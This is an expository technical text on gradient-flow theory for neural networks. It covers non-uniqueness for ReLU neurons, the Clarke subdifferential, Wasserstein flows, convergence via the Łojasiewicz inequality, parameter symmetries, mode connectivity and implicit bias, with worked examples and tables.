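With a smooth activation function, gradient flow has exactly one path from every starting point, and the path lasts for all time. Two different paths can't meet, because only one solution passes through each point, so no path reaches a stationary point in finite time unless it starts there. The path also depends continuously on the starting weights over any fixed stretch of time, although small differences in those weights can grow quickly.

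### A single ReLU neuron

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of the loss can jump too, and the theorem no longer applies. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, showed with one neuron and one training example that gradient flow can then have more than one path. A slightly simpler version of their example has the output a·max(w, 0) on the input 1, with label 1 and loss ½(1 − a·max(w, 0))². While w is positive, gradient flow is

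da/dt = (1 − aw)w, dw/dt = (1 − aw)a.

While w is negative, the neuron outputs zero and neither weight changes. At w = 0 the output is also zero, so da/dt = 0 and dw/dt = s·a, where s is the chosen value of ReLU's derivative at zero.

Suppose the weights start at a = 1, w = 0. With s = 0 the velocity is zero, so the weights can stay there forever and the model returns 0. With s = 1, w starts to rise at once, and a² − w² stays constant while w is positive. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) uses this identity for every neuron of a network with one hidden layer. Since a² − w² starts at 1, the path must end where aw = 1 and a² − w² = 1, which gives a ≈ 1.27 and w ≈ 0.79, with zero loss.

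Both outcomes are limits of well-posed problems. E and Wojtowytsch point out that smooth approximations of ReLU with slope 0 at zero lead to the path that stays, and those with slope 1 at zero lead to the path that leaves. Other approximations delay the departure. The function ε·log(1 + e^((w − δ)/ε)) tends to ReLU as ε and δ tend to zero. If δ = ε·log(T/ε) for any positive T, the neuron stays near w = 0 until about time T and then leaves. Each smooth problem has exactly one path, but the limit of these paths depends on the approximations used.

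Now suppose the weights start at a = −1, w = 0.5. The output is −0.5, which is too low, and because a is negative, gradient flow pushes w down. It reaches 0 at about time 0.45, when a ≈ −0.87. With s = 1 the path can't continue:

- It can't stay at w = 0, because the equation there gives w the velocity −0.87.
- It can't go below zero, because the equation there gives w no velocity at all.
- It can't go back above zero, because w falls there.

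With s = 0, w stays at 0 and the model returns 0 from then on. Gradient descent does not have this problem with s = 1, because a step moves w slightly below zero, where it stops.

Boursier and colleagues prove that the problem also occurs in networks with more than one neuron. They consider networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error on orthogonal inputs from small random starting weights. For any fixed s from 0 to 1, a path exists for all time if and only if s = 0.

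With this choice, a solution exists but is not unique. The path that stops at w = 0 changes velocity abruptly, from −0.87 to 0, so it doesn't satisfy the differential equation at that instant. Counting it as a solution requires Carathéodory's weaker definition, under which a path need only satisfy the integral equation θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫F(θ(τ))dτ, so the differential equation can fail at isolated times. But this definition also allows a neuron that starts at a = 1, w = 0 to stay there until any time T and then leave, because the differential equation fails only at T. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, give the same pair of examples for a classification loss.

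### The Clarke subdifferential

One can allow a range of values for the derivative at zero instead of picking one. The Clarke subdifferential of the loss at θ, written ∂L(θ), is the set of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching θ, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Where the gradient is continuous, the set contains only the gradient.

As (a, w) approaches (1, 0), the gradient tends to (0, −1) from the side w > 0 and is (0, 0) on the side w < 0. The Clarke subdifferential ∂L(θ) at this point is therefore the set of vectors (0, −s) with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1. Gradient flow becomes a differential inclusion, which requires dθ/dt to equal minus some member of ∂L(θ) at almost every time.

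A solution of this inclusion always exists for at least a short time, but Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) note in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that it may not be unique. At a ≈ −0.87, w = 0, the permitted velocities of w run from −0.87 to 0, so the path can stay still. At a = 1, w = 0, they run from 0 to 1, so the neuron can either stay or leave. It can't leave at half speed, because the gradient is unique as soon as w is positive, so only the time of departure is undetermined.

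| Rule at w = 0 | From a = 1, w = 0 | From a = −1, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative 0 | Infinitely many paths, one for each departure time and one that stays | One path, which stops at w = 0 |
| Derivative 1 | One path, which leaves at once | No path after about time 0.45 |
| Clarke subdifferential | Infinitely many paths, as with derivative 0 | One path, which stops at w = 0 |

### Conditions that restore uniqueness

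Much of the trouble disappears if the inputs come from a distribution with a density instead of a finite list. A neuron with non-zero input weights is at its corner only for inputs on a hyperplane, and these then have probability zero, so the value of s no longer affects the average loss or its gradient at such weights.

Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows*, proved a theorem of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, assuming squared error, a continuous target and inputs with a bounded density on a cube. The theorem guarantees a path from every starting point, but guarantees uniqueness only among paths on which degenerate neurons stay degenerate. A neuron is degenerate when its input weights and added constant are all zero. It is then at its corner for every input, and can either stay degenerate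 or stop being degenerate, much as in the one-neuron example.

E and Wojtowytsch describe a similar result for sufficiently regular data distributions and explain why the argument fails with several hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives a function of the input that can be zero on a whole region without being zero everywhere, just as max(x, 0) is zero for all negative x. The neuron can then be at its corner with positive probability.

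Real training sets are finite, and for finite sets theorists often assume that the training path belongs to a certain class. Min and colleagues call a path regular if a neuron that has become inactive on every training input stays inactive. Town and colleagues assume that once the signal a neuron receives from a training example reaches zero, it stays at zero. Both assumptions match what gradient descent does with s = 0.

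Min and colleagues consider the excluded paths rare because they require very specific starting weights, which random initialisation avoids. This is convincing for the losses they study, which always push an output towards the sign of its label, but less clear for squared error. With squared error, all starting weights close to a = −1, w = 0.5 lead to w = 0, so reaching the corner isn't rare. The neuron has to stay there while the output is below the label. If other neurons later raised the output above the label, the permitted velocities of w would become positive and the neuron could leave at any moment.

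### The derivative at zero in software

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three widely used software libraries for training networks, all set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) restate two theorems of Bolte and Pauwels that explain why this value should hardly matter.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients, uses a value s for the derivative of ReLU at 0. For ReLU networks built from standard operations, it provably returns the true gradient at all weights outside a set of volume zero, whatever the value of s. On that set it can be wrong even where the function is smooth. For example, max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) equals x and has slope 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 2s at x = 0, which is 0 under the usual convention.

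The other theorem is that if one draws the starting weights and the step size at random, then with probability one gradient descent produces exactly the same weights throughout training for every value of s. A continuous path must pass through w = 0 to get from one side to the other, but a sequence of steps almost always jumps over it.

Both theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits. The copies had the same starting weights and batches, but one used s = 0 and the other s = 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in these libraries, their weights were identical until step 65, when one neuron received a signal of exactly zero and the weights immediately diverged. In 64-bit arithmetic, the weights stayed identical.

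Bertoin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random settings of the weights for a network with three hidden layers, and compared the gradients for s = 0 and s = 1 across the whole dataset. In 16-bit arithmetic, every setting had at least one batch for which the two gradients differed. The same was true of 40 per cent of the settings in 32-bit arithmetic and none in 64-bit. Differences were rare, affecting only about two batches in a million in 32-bit arithmetic, but they were typically about 25 times as large as the gradient itself.

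The choice of s also affected test accuracy when Bertoin and colleagues trained an image classifier in 32-bit arithmetic. Values above about 0.1 in magnitude lowered accuracy, and s = 0 seemed to work best. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect on this classifier but not on a second, more sensitive one. A description of the training procedure that omits the derivative at zero may therefore not determine the trained function.

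### Very wide networks

For a network with one very wide hidden layer, one can follow the distribution of the neurons instead of each neuron separately. Let the output be the average (1/m)ΣΦ(uᵢ) over its m neurons, where uᵢ lists the weights of neuron i and Φ(uᵢ) is that neuron's contribution. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the output depends only on the distribution of the uᵢ. An infinitely wide network corresponds to a general probability distribution μ over possible neurons, with output ∫Φ dμ.

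The usual distance between two such distributions is the Wasserstein distance W₂. It is the square root of the smallest average squared distance the neurons must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each neuron has a single weight, a network with neurons at 0 and 1 is at distance 0.1 from a network with neurons at 0.1 and 1.1. Swapping the two neurons in the first network gives a network at distance zero from it.

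Wasserstein gradient flow is steepest descent with respect to this distance. Every neuron moves against the gradient of the loss with respect to its own weights, multiplied by m so that the speed doesn't vanish as the network widens. The distribution obeys

∂μ/∂t = −div(vμ),

where v(u) is the velocity of a neuron with weights u. In the simplest case, each neuron has one weight and contributes Φ(u) = u, so the output is the average weight M. With the loss ½(1 − M)², every neuron has velocity 1 − M. If the weights start with a standard normal distribution, the distribution keeps its shape and its mean at time t is 1 − e^(−t).

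Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, proved that this flow is well-posed over finite times. Their assumptions are as follows:

- Φ is differentiable, and its derivative grows at most linearly with the size of the weights.
- On a ball of radius r, this derivative is Lipschitz with a constant that grows at most linearly with r.
- The loss, as a function of the output, is non-negative and differentiable. Its derivative is Lipschitz on bounded sets, and bounded on any set where the loss stays below a fixed level.
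- The starting distribution is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails shrink at least as fast as those of some normal distribution.

Exactly one Wasserstein gradient flow then starts from each initial distribution, and it exists for all time. If a sequence of sub-Gaussian initial distributions converges in W₂ to another, their flows converge uniformly over any fixed time interval to the flow from the limit.

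The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose activation function, such as tanh or GELU, has a bounded and Lipschitz derivative. This excludes ReLU. The theorem also covers a single layer of attention, a component of language models, with the number of attention heads in place of the number of neurons. Petit and colleagues note that an earlier theorem required some or all of the starting weights, depending on the model, to lie in a bounded region. Their theorem allows starting weights drawn from the normal distributions that practitioners often use.

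Continuity in W₂ implies that, with this scaling, the random seed matters less as the network widens, provided that the training time doesn't grow with the width. A finite network is a distribution concentrated at m points. If two networks draw their neurons independently from the same normal distribution, both sets of points approach that distribution as m grows. By continuity, their outputs then approach each other over any fixed training time.

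### Whether the path settles at one point

A path that exists for all time need not converge. It can go to infinity, as in the one-weight classifier. A bounded path must slow down, because the integral of its squared speed is at most the initial loss, but it can still travel an infinite distance.

Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, recalls examples going back to 1944, called Mexican hat functions, in which a gradient path comes arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle, again and again. One such function, in polar coordinates r and φ, is

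f(r, φ) = e^(−z)·[1 − A·sin(φ − z)],

with z = 1/(1 − r²) and A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴) for r below 1, and f = 0 elsewhere. Away from the centre it has derivatives of every order, and a small change near the centre makes it smooth there too. It is positive inside the circle and zero on it, so every point of the circle is a minimiser.

A path that starts on the spiral φ = z stays on it, with r rising towards 1 and the angle growing without bound. For large t the angle is about log t and the loss about 1/t. Each turn multiplies the elapsed time by e^(2π), about 535, so anyone watching the run would probably conclude that it had converged. If different points on the circle gave different predictions, the predictions would never converge.

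Such behaviour is impossible for analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. *On the family of trajectories of an analytic gradient flow* (2019) gives the precise result, due to Stanisław Łojasiewicz. A gradient path can keep returning close to at most one point, and that point must be critical, meaning that the gradient there is zero. A bounded path must therefore converge.

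The reason is an inequality that also carries Łojasiewicz's name. Near any critical point θ* of an analytic loss, there are constants C and β, with β at least ½ and less than 1, such that

|L(θ) − L(θ*)|^β ≤ C‖∇L(θ)‖.

The gradient therefore can't be too small compared with the excess loss L − L(θ*). While the path remains near θ* and its loss is above L(θ*), (L − L(θ*))^(1−β) falls at a rate of at least (1 − β)/C times the speed. The remaining length of the path is then at most C(L − L(θ*))^(1−β)/(1 − β), which is finite. In Model B, ‖∇L‖² = 2(u² + v²)L, so the inequality holds near every minimiser with β = ½. On the spiral, the gradient is about as small as the loss itself, so the inequality fails for every β below 1.

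Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the result applies to networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations trained on any finite training set with squared error or cross-entropy. Weight decay keeps the path bounded, because the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² can't exceed the initial total loss. For these networks with weight decay, gradient flow from any starting point exists for all time, is unique and converges to a single point.

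Eberle and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, every training path that doesn't diverge to infinity converges to a critical point, provided that the target and the input density are piecewise polynomial. At time t, the loss along such a path is within a constant times 1/(1 + t) of its limit.

These results concern gradient flow, and gradient descent can behave differently if its step size is too large. On Model A with step size 2, a first weight that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 2 forever, although under gradient flow it converges to 1.

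The limit of a convergent path need not be a minimiser either. The neuron that stops at a ≈ −0.87, w = 0 has a loss of ½ there, although other weights give zero loss. For very wide networks, Petit and colleagues assume that the Wasserstein gradient flow converges in W₂ and prove that its limit then has the lowest possible loss, under further conditions that include a starting distribution covering the whole space of weights.

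## When two solutions are the same and when they differ

Training runs that start from different weights usually end at different weights, and this difference changes the predictions of Model A but not those of Model B. For a larger network, the first step is to find which changes to the weights leave the function it computes unchanged.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of m neurons and one output computes

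f(x) = d + Σcᵢ·max(aᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0),

where aᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its added constant and cᵢ is its output weight. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the neurons can swap places, each taking its own aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ along, and the function stays the same. Ten neurons have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has the square of that number, about 13 trillion.

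Multiplying aᵢ and bᵢ by any s > 0 and dividing cᵢ by s also leaves the function unchanged, because max(sz, 0) = s·max(z, 0). The factor s can differ between neurons, so the weights of a ten-neuron layer belong to a ten-dimensional family that gives the same function. Both changes work the same way in every hidden layer of a deeper network.

Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale a neuron. Its penalty on one neuron is proportional to s²(‖aᵢ‖² + bᵢ²) + cᵢ²/s², which is lowest at exactly one positive s if cᵢ is nonzero and aᵢ and bᵢ are not both zero. Neurons can still be reordered, because their order doesn't affect the penalty. If a minimiser has ten different neurons in a layer, there are at least 10! = 3,628,800 minimisers, one for each order.

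Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but rescaling them does not. With ten neurons, sign flips and reorderings give 2¹⁰ · 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of the weights.

### Recovering the weights from the function

For tanh networks, the function essentially determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, trace the result to Sussmann, who in 1992 gave conditions under which the smallest sigmoidal network for a function is unique up to such changes. If a network has a removable neuron, other changes also preserve the function. For example, if cᵢ is zero, aᵢ can take any value. Fefferman gave conditions for uniqueness in tanh networks in 1994, and according to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks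 through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), later work showed that reordering and sign flips are the only sources of redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture.

ReLU networks are harder, but we can learn much about their weights from their folds, the places where the slope of the output changes. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on along a line or hyperplane in input space, which usually produces a fold there. The fold's position gives the neuron's input weights and added constant, up to a common factor. A neuron in the second hidden layer has a fold that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer fold. Suppose such a neuron receives x₂ + w·max(x₁, 0) in some region. Its fold is the line x₂ = 0 where x₁ is negative and the line x₂ = −wx₁ where x₁ is positive, so the bend gives w.

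In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) turned this observation into an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. It looks for changes of slope along random lines, fits a hyperplane to each fold it finds, and checks whether the fold continues straight far away. Folds that stay straight belong to the first layer. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Their theorem requires that the folds of every two connected neurons cross, and that the slope really changes at every fold.

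Folds alone don't show on which side a neuron is active. Since max(−z, 0) = max(z, 0) − z, reversing a neuron changes the function only by a linear term, and several such terms can cancel:

max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) + max(−x₁ − x₂, 0) = max(−x₁, 0) + max(−x₂, 0) + max(x₁ + x₂, 0).

The two sides are networks with three neurons each, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. They are equal only if the three weight vectors sum to zero, which almost never happens with randomly drawn weights. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) report in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that work by Petzka and colleagues and by Ramakrishnan has settled the question for one hidden layer, where the function determines the weights up to order and scale outside exceptional cases like this one.

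For deeper networks, the theorems guarantee only that some weights have this property. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that such weights exist when no layer is wider than the one before it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved the same in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) for networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two units wide. Their proof also excludes all other weights of the same architecture, whereas some earlier proofs excluded only alternatives that met the same technical conditions. In each case, the weights with this property fill a region of positive volume, which may be a small part of the whole space.

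### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby and colleagues call any other function-preserving change a hidden symmetry. In networks with at least two hidden layers, the weights that have hidden symmetries also fill a region of positive volume, so these symmetries are not a rare coincidence. The simplest kind comes from a neuron that never switches on. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes max(−h₁ − h₂ − 1, 0), where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of first-layer ReLU neurons. Since h₁ and h₂ can't be negative, the neuron always returns zero. All its input weights can then move a little, and its output weights can take any value, without changing the network's function. Hidden symmetries also arise when two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input. The weight between them has no effect, because at least one of them outputs zero on every input.

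To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension of random networks. This is the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. They computed it as the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, over a large sample of inputs. Rescaling removes one dimension per hidden neuron, so the maximum is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, and a lower value suggests a hidden symmetry.

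| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Five | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The table gives the share of 5,000 random networks that reached the maximum when the input was as wide as the hidden layers. The share fell slightly when the input stayed at five numbers and only the hidden layers widened. These networks were small and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about large trained models, but they show that the weights with no hidden symmetries can be a small minority in a deep, narrow network.

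In tanh networks, extra redundancy comes from removable neurons. But Grillo and Montúfar proved that in deep ReLU networks, a continuous family of different weights can give the same function even when no smaller network of the same depth can compute it. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the whole network's function doesn't determine all the weights. Checking a network layer by layer can therefore miss a redundancy.

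They also described all the function-preserving changes for almost all weights of a class of ReLU networks with two hidden layers. For the same class, they found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two networks compute the same function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* covers ReLU networks of any depth and shows that a complete list of rules for such changes must include some that alter several layers at once.

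### Similar functions with distant weights

A small change in the weights changes the function only a little on any bounded set of inputs. The converse is false, even after one allows for equivalent weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, give several examples with one hidden layer and no added constants. One is the function

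g(x) = k·max(kx₁, 0) − k·max(kx₁ − x₂/k², 0).

When x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the value of g is never more than 1/k from zero. With k = 100, g is within 0.01 of the zero function, which a network computes when all its weights are zero. But g has a slope of 10,000 inside a thin wedge, and any two-neuron network that computes it must have a weight of at least 100.

Comparing slopes as well as values excludes this example but not the next. Two identical neurons, each computing max(x₁, 0) with output weight 1, together give 2max(x₁, 0). The target is 2max(x₁, 0) + 0.01·max(x₂, 0), so the slopes of the two functions differ by at most 0.01. To match the target with two neurons, one must supply the whole first term and the other the second, so the input weights of one neuron have to turn from the direction (1, 0) to the direction (0, 1). At least one weight must change by 1 or more, even if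 0.01 is replaced by any smaller positive number.

Berner and colleagues then found restrictions that exclude all such cases. Each neuron's largest input weight must equal its largest output weight in absolute value, no two neurons may have the same direction, and the last two input weights of every neuron must be positive. If the slopes of two functions from this restricted family differ by at most δ, then for any weights that produce the first function, there are weights that produce the second with no single weight differing by more than 4√δ. For δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.04. The first two restrictions don't reduce the set of functions that the network can compute. The third does, but adding two constant inputs and one neuron restores the lost functions.

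Ordinary training does not impose these restrictions, so a small change in the labels may require only a slightly different function but very different weights. The problem also affects gradient descent, because it changes the weights in small steps. Berner and colleagues point out that weights can be a local minimum, with no better weights nearby, even though a slightly different function would have a lower loss.

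### How many exact fits there are

All the changes so far preserve the function exactly or nearly so. An overparameterised network has much more freedom, because its training data fix its outputs on only finitely many inputs. Cooper (2018) calculated the extent of this freedom in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*.

Suppose a network has p weights and must output n numbers in total across the training data. An exact fit then solves n equations in p unknowns. If p is greater than n, the training inputs are all different, and the activation function has derivatives of every order, then the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, though one may first have to change the labels by an arbitrarily small amount.

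The proof uses the map from the weights to the network's n outputs on the training data. By Sard's theorem, for all label vectors outside a set of volume zero, the derivative of this map has rank n at every exact fit. Each constraint then lowers the dimension of the set of exact fits by one. Model B has two weights and one constraint, and its exact fits form the hyperbola uv = 1. Any other non-zero label, however small, also gives a hyperbola. A label of 0 gives the two lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin, so the set is not a smooth curve there.

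The surface may also be empty, since some networks can't fit their data exactly. Cooper proved that such a fit exists if the last hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples and the activation function is a smoothed ReLU (zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones).

Each neuron has one weight per input and an added constant, so a network of this kind with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 60 neurons and one output has (10 + 1)·60 + (60 + 1)·1 = 721 weights, by the formula in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020). Fitting 50 training examples exactly imposes 50 constraints, so the exact fits form a surface of dimension 721 − 50 = 671. With three outputs there would be 843 weights and 150 constraints, and the dimension would be 693.

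Most of these directions change the function. The calculation is easiest with ReLU, where the count of 671 also holds near any exact fit at which the 50 constraints are independent and no neuron is exactly at its corner on a training input. Rescaling accounts for 60 of the 671 directions. If the functional dimension has its maximum value, 721 − 60 = 661, the other 611 directions all change the network's output on some input while keeping every training output fixed. All the exact fits agree on the training data, but for some labels that the network can't match, the best fits can differ even there.

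The number of directions doesn't show how large these changes are or whether they affect inputs that matter. It also depends on the data being scarce. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks with one hidden layer under the opposite assumption, that the narrowest network able to fit the data has only one exact fit, up to reordering its neurons. In a wider network, the exact fits then form flat pieces that connect to one another.

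A spare neuron, whose output weight is zero, can provide such a connection. Its input weights can move freely until they match those of another neuron. The other neuron's output weight can then shift gradually to the spare one, until the two have exchanged roles. The function stays the same along this entire continuous path.

### Whether separately trained networks match

Although the exact fits vary so much, training might always reach the same function, with only the order of the neurons differing. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured a testable version of this idea, that two independently trained networks usually have no loss barrier between them once the neurons of one are put in the right order.

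The loss barrier between two networks can depend on the order of their hidden neurons, even when both networks compute the same function. For example, |x| equals max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so two networks can compute it with all output weights equal to 1, one with input weights 1 and −1 and the other with −1 and 1. Halfway between them, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, both with label 1, the loss is 0 for each network and 1 at the midpoint. Swapping the second network's neurons makes the two sets of weights identical, which removes the barrier.

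Trying every order is impossible for networks of realistic size, since a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa presented three algorithms that search for a good order. The algorithms removed the barrier between large ResNets, a common type of image classifier, within seconds to minutes. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes this success with two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as representative of the approach. The algorithms did not succeed with narrow networks, so *Git Re-Basin* treats reordering as a necessary part of the explanation but not the whole of it. Reordering also does not remove the barriers that experiments have found between runs from nearly identical starting weights.

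Even finding no loss barrier between two networks would not show that they are the same. In Model A, the loss is zero all along the line from (1, 0.3) to (1, −2), although the models at its ends make different predictions. The absence of a barrier shows that the weights between two networks also fit the data, but it does not directly show whether the networks agree on other inputs.

The evidence also concerns pairs of networks, and the reordering of a network may depend on its partner. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this pairwise claim from a stronger one, that each network has a single reordering that removes its barriers to all the others at once. The stronger claim would hold if training always produced the same neurons in a different order. Existing results supported only the pairwise claim, but there was some evidence for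 the stronger one, since barriers among three networks shrank as the networks widened. A single reordering also aligned two networks at every stage of their training, and at every stage of pruning.

Reordering neurons may be too narrow a notion of equivalence. In a network without activation functions, any invertible linear change G to the hidden layer leaves the output the same, because (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this larger family of changes to show how reordering helps connect solutions. When the weight matrices are square and invertible, the exact fits can lie in separate pieces, because G can't pass continuously from a positive to a negative determinant without becoming non-invertible. Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of the determinant, so once swaps are allowed, a continuous path connects any two exact fits,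 though not necessarily a straight one. Model B has only one hidden neuron, so no swap can connect its two branches.

Different weights can also compute the same function in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models. In the basic form of attention, the score between two tokens with vectors x and y is (Qx)·(Ky), where Q and K are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix G, replacing Q with GQ and K with (G⁻¹)ᵀK leaves every score unchanged.

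| Part of the network | Changes that always preserve the function | Equivalent weights for ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh layer | Reordering and sign flips | About 3.7 billion separate settings |
| ReLU layer | Reordering and positive rescaling | 3,628,800 families, each of dimension 10 |
| Linear layer | Any invertible linear change | A family of dimension 100 |
| Attention scores | Any invertible linear change of Q, with the matching change of K | A family of dimension 100 |

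Two transformers can therefore compute the same function even when no reordering makes their weights match, so they may be equivalent even if a search over reorderings fails to align them. Grillo and Montúfar note that researchers have only recently begun to classify the symmetries of transformers, citing 2025 work by Tran and colleagues.

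## How training picks one solution among many

The exact fits of an overparameterised network may form a set with hundreds of dimensions, but each training run ends at only one of them. Which one depends on the data, the starting weights, the update rule and the way the weights enter the function. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some minimisers rather than others without an explicit penalty. For a few simple models, one can calculate exactly where a run will end.

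### The nearest exact fit

In linear regression with the loss ½‖Xw − y‖², each row of X is a training input and y lists the labels. Suppose there are more weights than examples and at least one exact fit. The gradient, Xᵀ(Xw − y), is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Those directions are the ones that leave every training output unchanged.

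Let p be the exact fit nearest to the starting weights w₀. The line from p to w₀ meets the set of exact fits at a right angle, so w₀ − p is a weighted sum of training inputs. Since Xp = y, each step gives

w(next) − p = (I − ηXᵀX)(w − p).

The eigenvalues of XᵀX are all positive on the span of the training inputs. If s is the largest eigenvalue and the step size η is below 2/s, each gradient step multiplies every component of w − p along an eigenvector by a number strictly between −1 and 1, so w converges to p at a geometric rate.

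In Model A, the two-feature example, s is 1, so any step size below 2 works. The exact fits are the points with w₁ = 1, and the one nearest to (0, 0.3) is (1, 0.3). A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), the exact fit with the smallest norm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the same result for gradient flow from the origin, and adds that the choice of coordinates for the weights changes which fit is nearest.

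A change of units can change which solution gradient descent reaches. Suppose a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ has one training example, the input (2, 1) with label 1, so it fits exactly when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (0.4, 0.2). If w₂ is written as 10v, and w₁ and v are trained from zero instead, the model can represent the same functions, but gradient descent ends at w₁ ≈ 0.02 and w₂ ≈ 0.96. The prediction on (0, 1) rises from 0.2 to 0.96, although the data and the starting function are the same.

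### A conserved quantity

Gradient flow on Model B's loss, ½(uv − 1)², is

du/dt = (1 − uv)v, dv/dt = (1 − uv)u.

The squares u² and v² both change at the rate 2uv(1 − uv), so u² − v² stays constant, as a² − w² did for the active ReLU neuron. This difference and the condition uv = 1 determine where the path ends. For a path that starts at (1, 0.5), the difference is 0.75. Substituting v = 1/u gives u⁴ − 0.75u² − 1 = 0, so the path ends near (1.20, 0.83). For a path that starts at (2, 0.1), the difference is 3.99 and the path ends near (2.06, 0.49).

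These end points are not quite the nearest exact fits. For example, the exact fit nearest to (1, 0.5) is about (1.22, 0.82). Gradient descent conserves u² − v² only approximately, since each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − uv)². The change is slight when steps are small, but near the largest stable step size, simple rules for predicting which solution training picks can fail altogether.

The choice among Model B's exact fits has no effect on predictions, but in larger models, similar conservation laws can affect the trained function.

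### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

A very wide network can change its output substantially while each weight moves only slightly. Let f(x; θ) be the output and g(x) its gradient with respect to the weights at the start θ₀. If the weights stay close to θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so the argument about nearest fits applies, with g(x) in place of the input. Under squared error, training ends at the function

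f(x; θ₀) + Σcᵢ·K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

and the coefficients cᵢ make the function match the training labels. The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a step that raises the output at one input also raises it at another. In Model A it is the dot product x·x′, which is zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so fitting the first input leaves the prediction on the second at its starting value.

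Petit and colleagues summarise how the kernel and the starting function behave as the width grows under the standard scaling for this regime. The kernel at a random start tends to a fixed function and stays close to it during training. The starting function remains random, and its values at any finite list of inputs tend to a joint normal distribution. In the limit, the seed therefore affects the trained function only through the starting function. If the starting function is set to zero, all seeds lead to the same trained function.

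The approximation requires g(x) to stay nearly constant, but a network changes g(x) when it learns features, which are internal signals suited to its task. The kernel then changes during training, so the initial kernel no longer determines the result. Petit and colleagues point out that other ways of scaling the weights preserve feature learning even at infinite width, so width alone doesn't put a network in the linearised regime. Town and colleagues describe that regime as unrepresentative of practice.

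A model with four weights, u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂, shows the transition. It returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂². All four weights start at the same value α, so the starting function is zero for every α. The training example is again (2, 1) with label 1. Gradient flow conserves the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂, and solving for its end point gives the following.

| Starting value α | Trained w₁ | Trained w₂, the prediction on (0, 1) | Growth of u₁ during training |
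|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | Sevenfold |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | Seventyfold |

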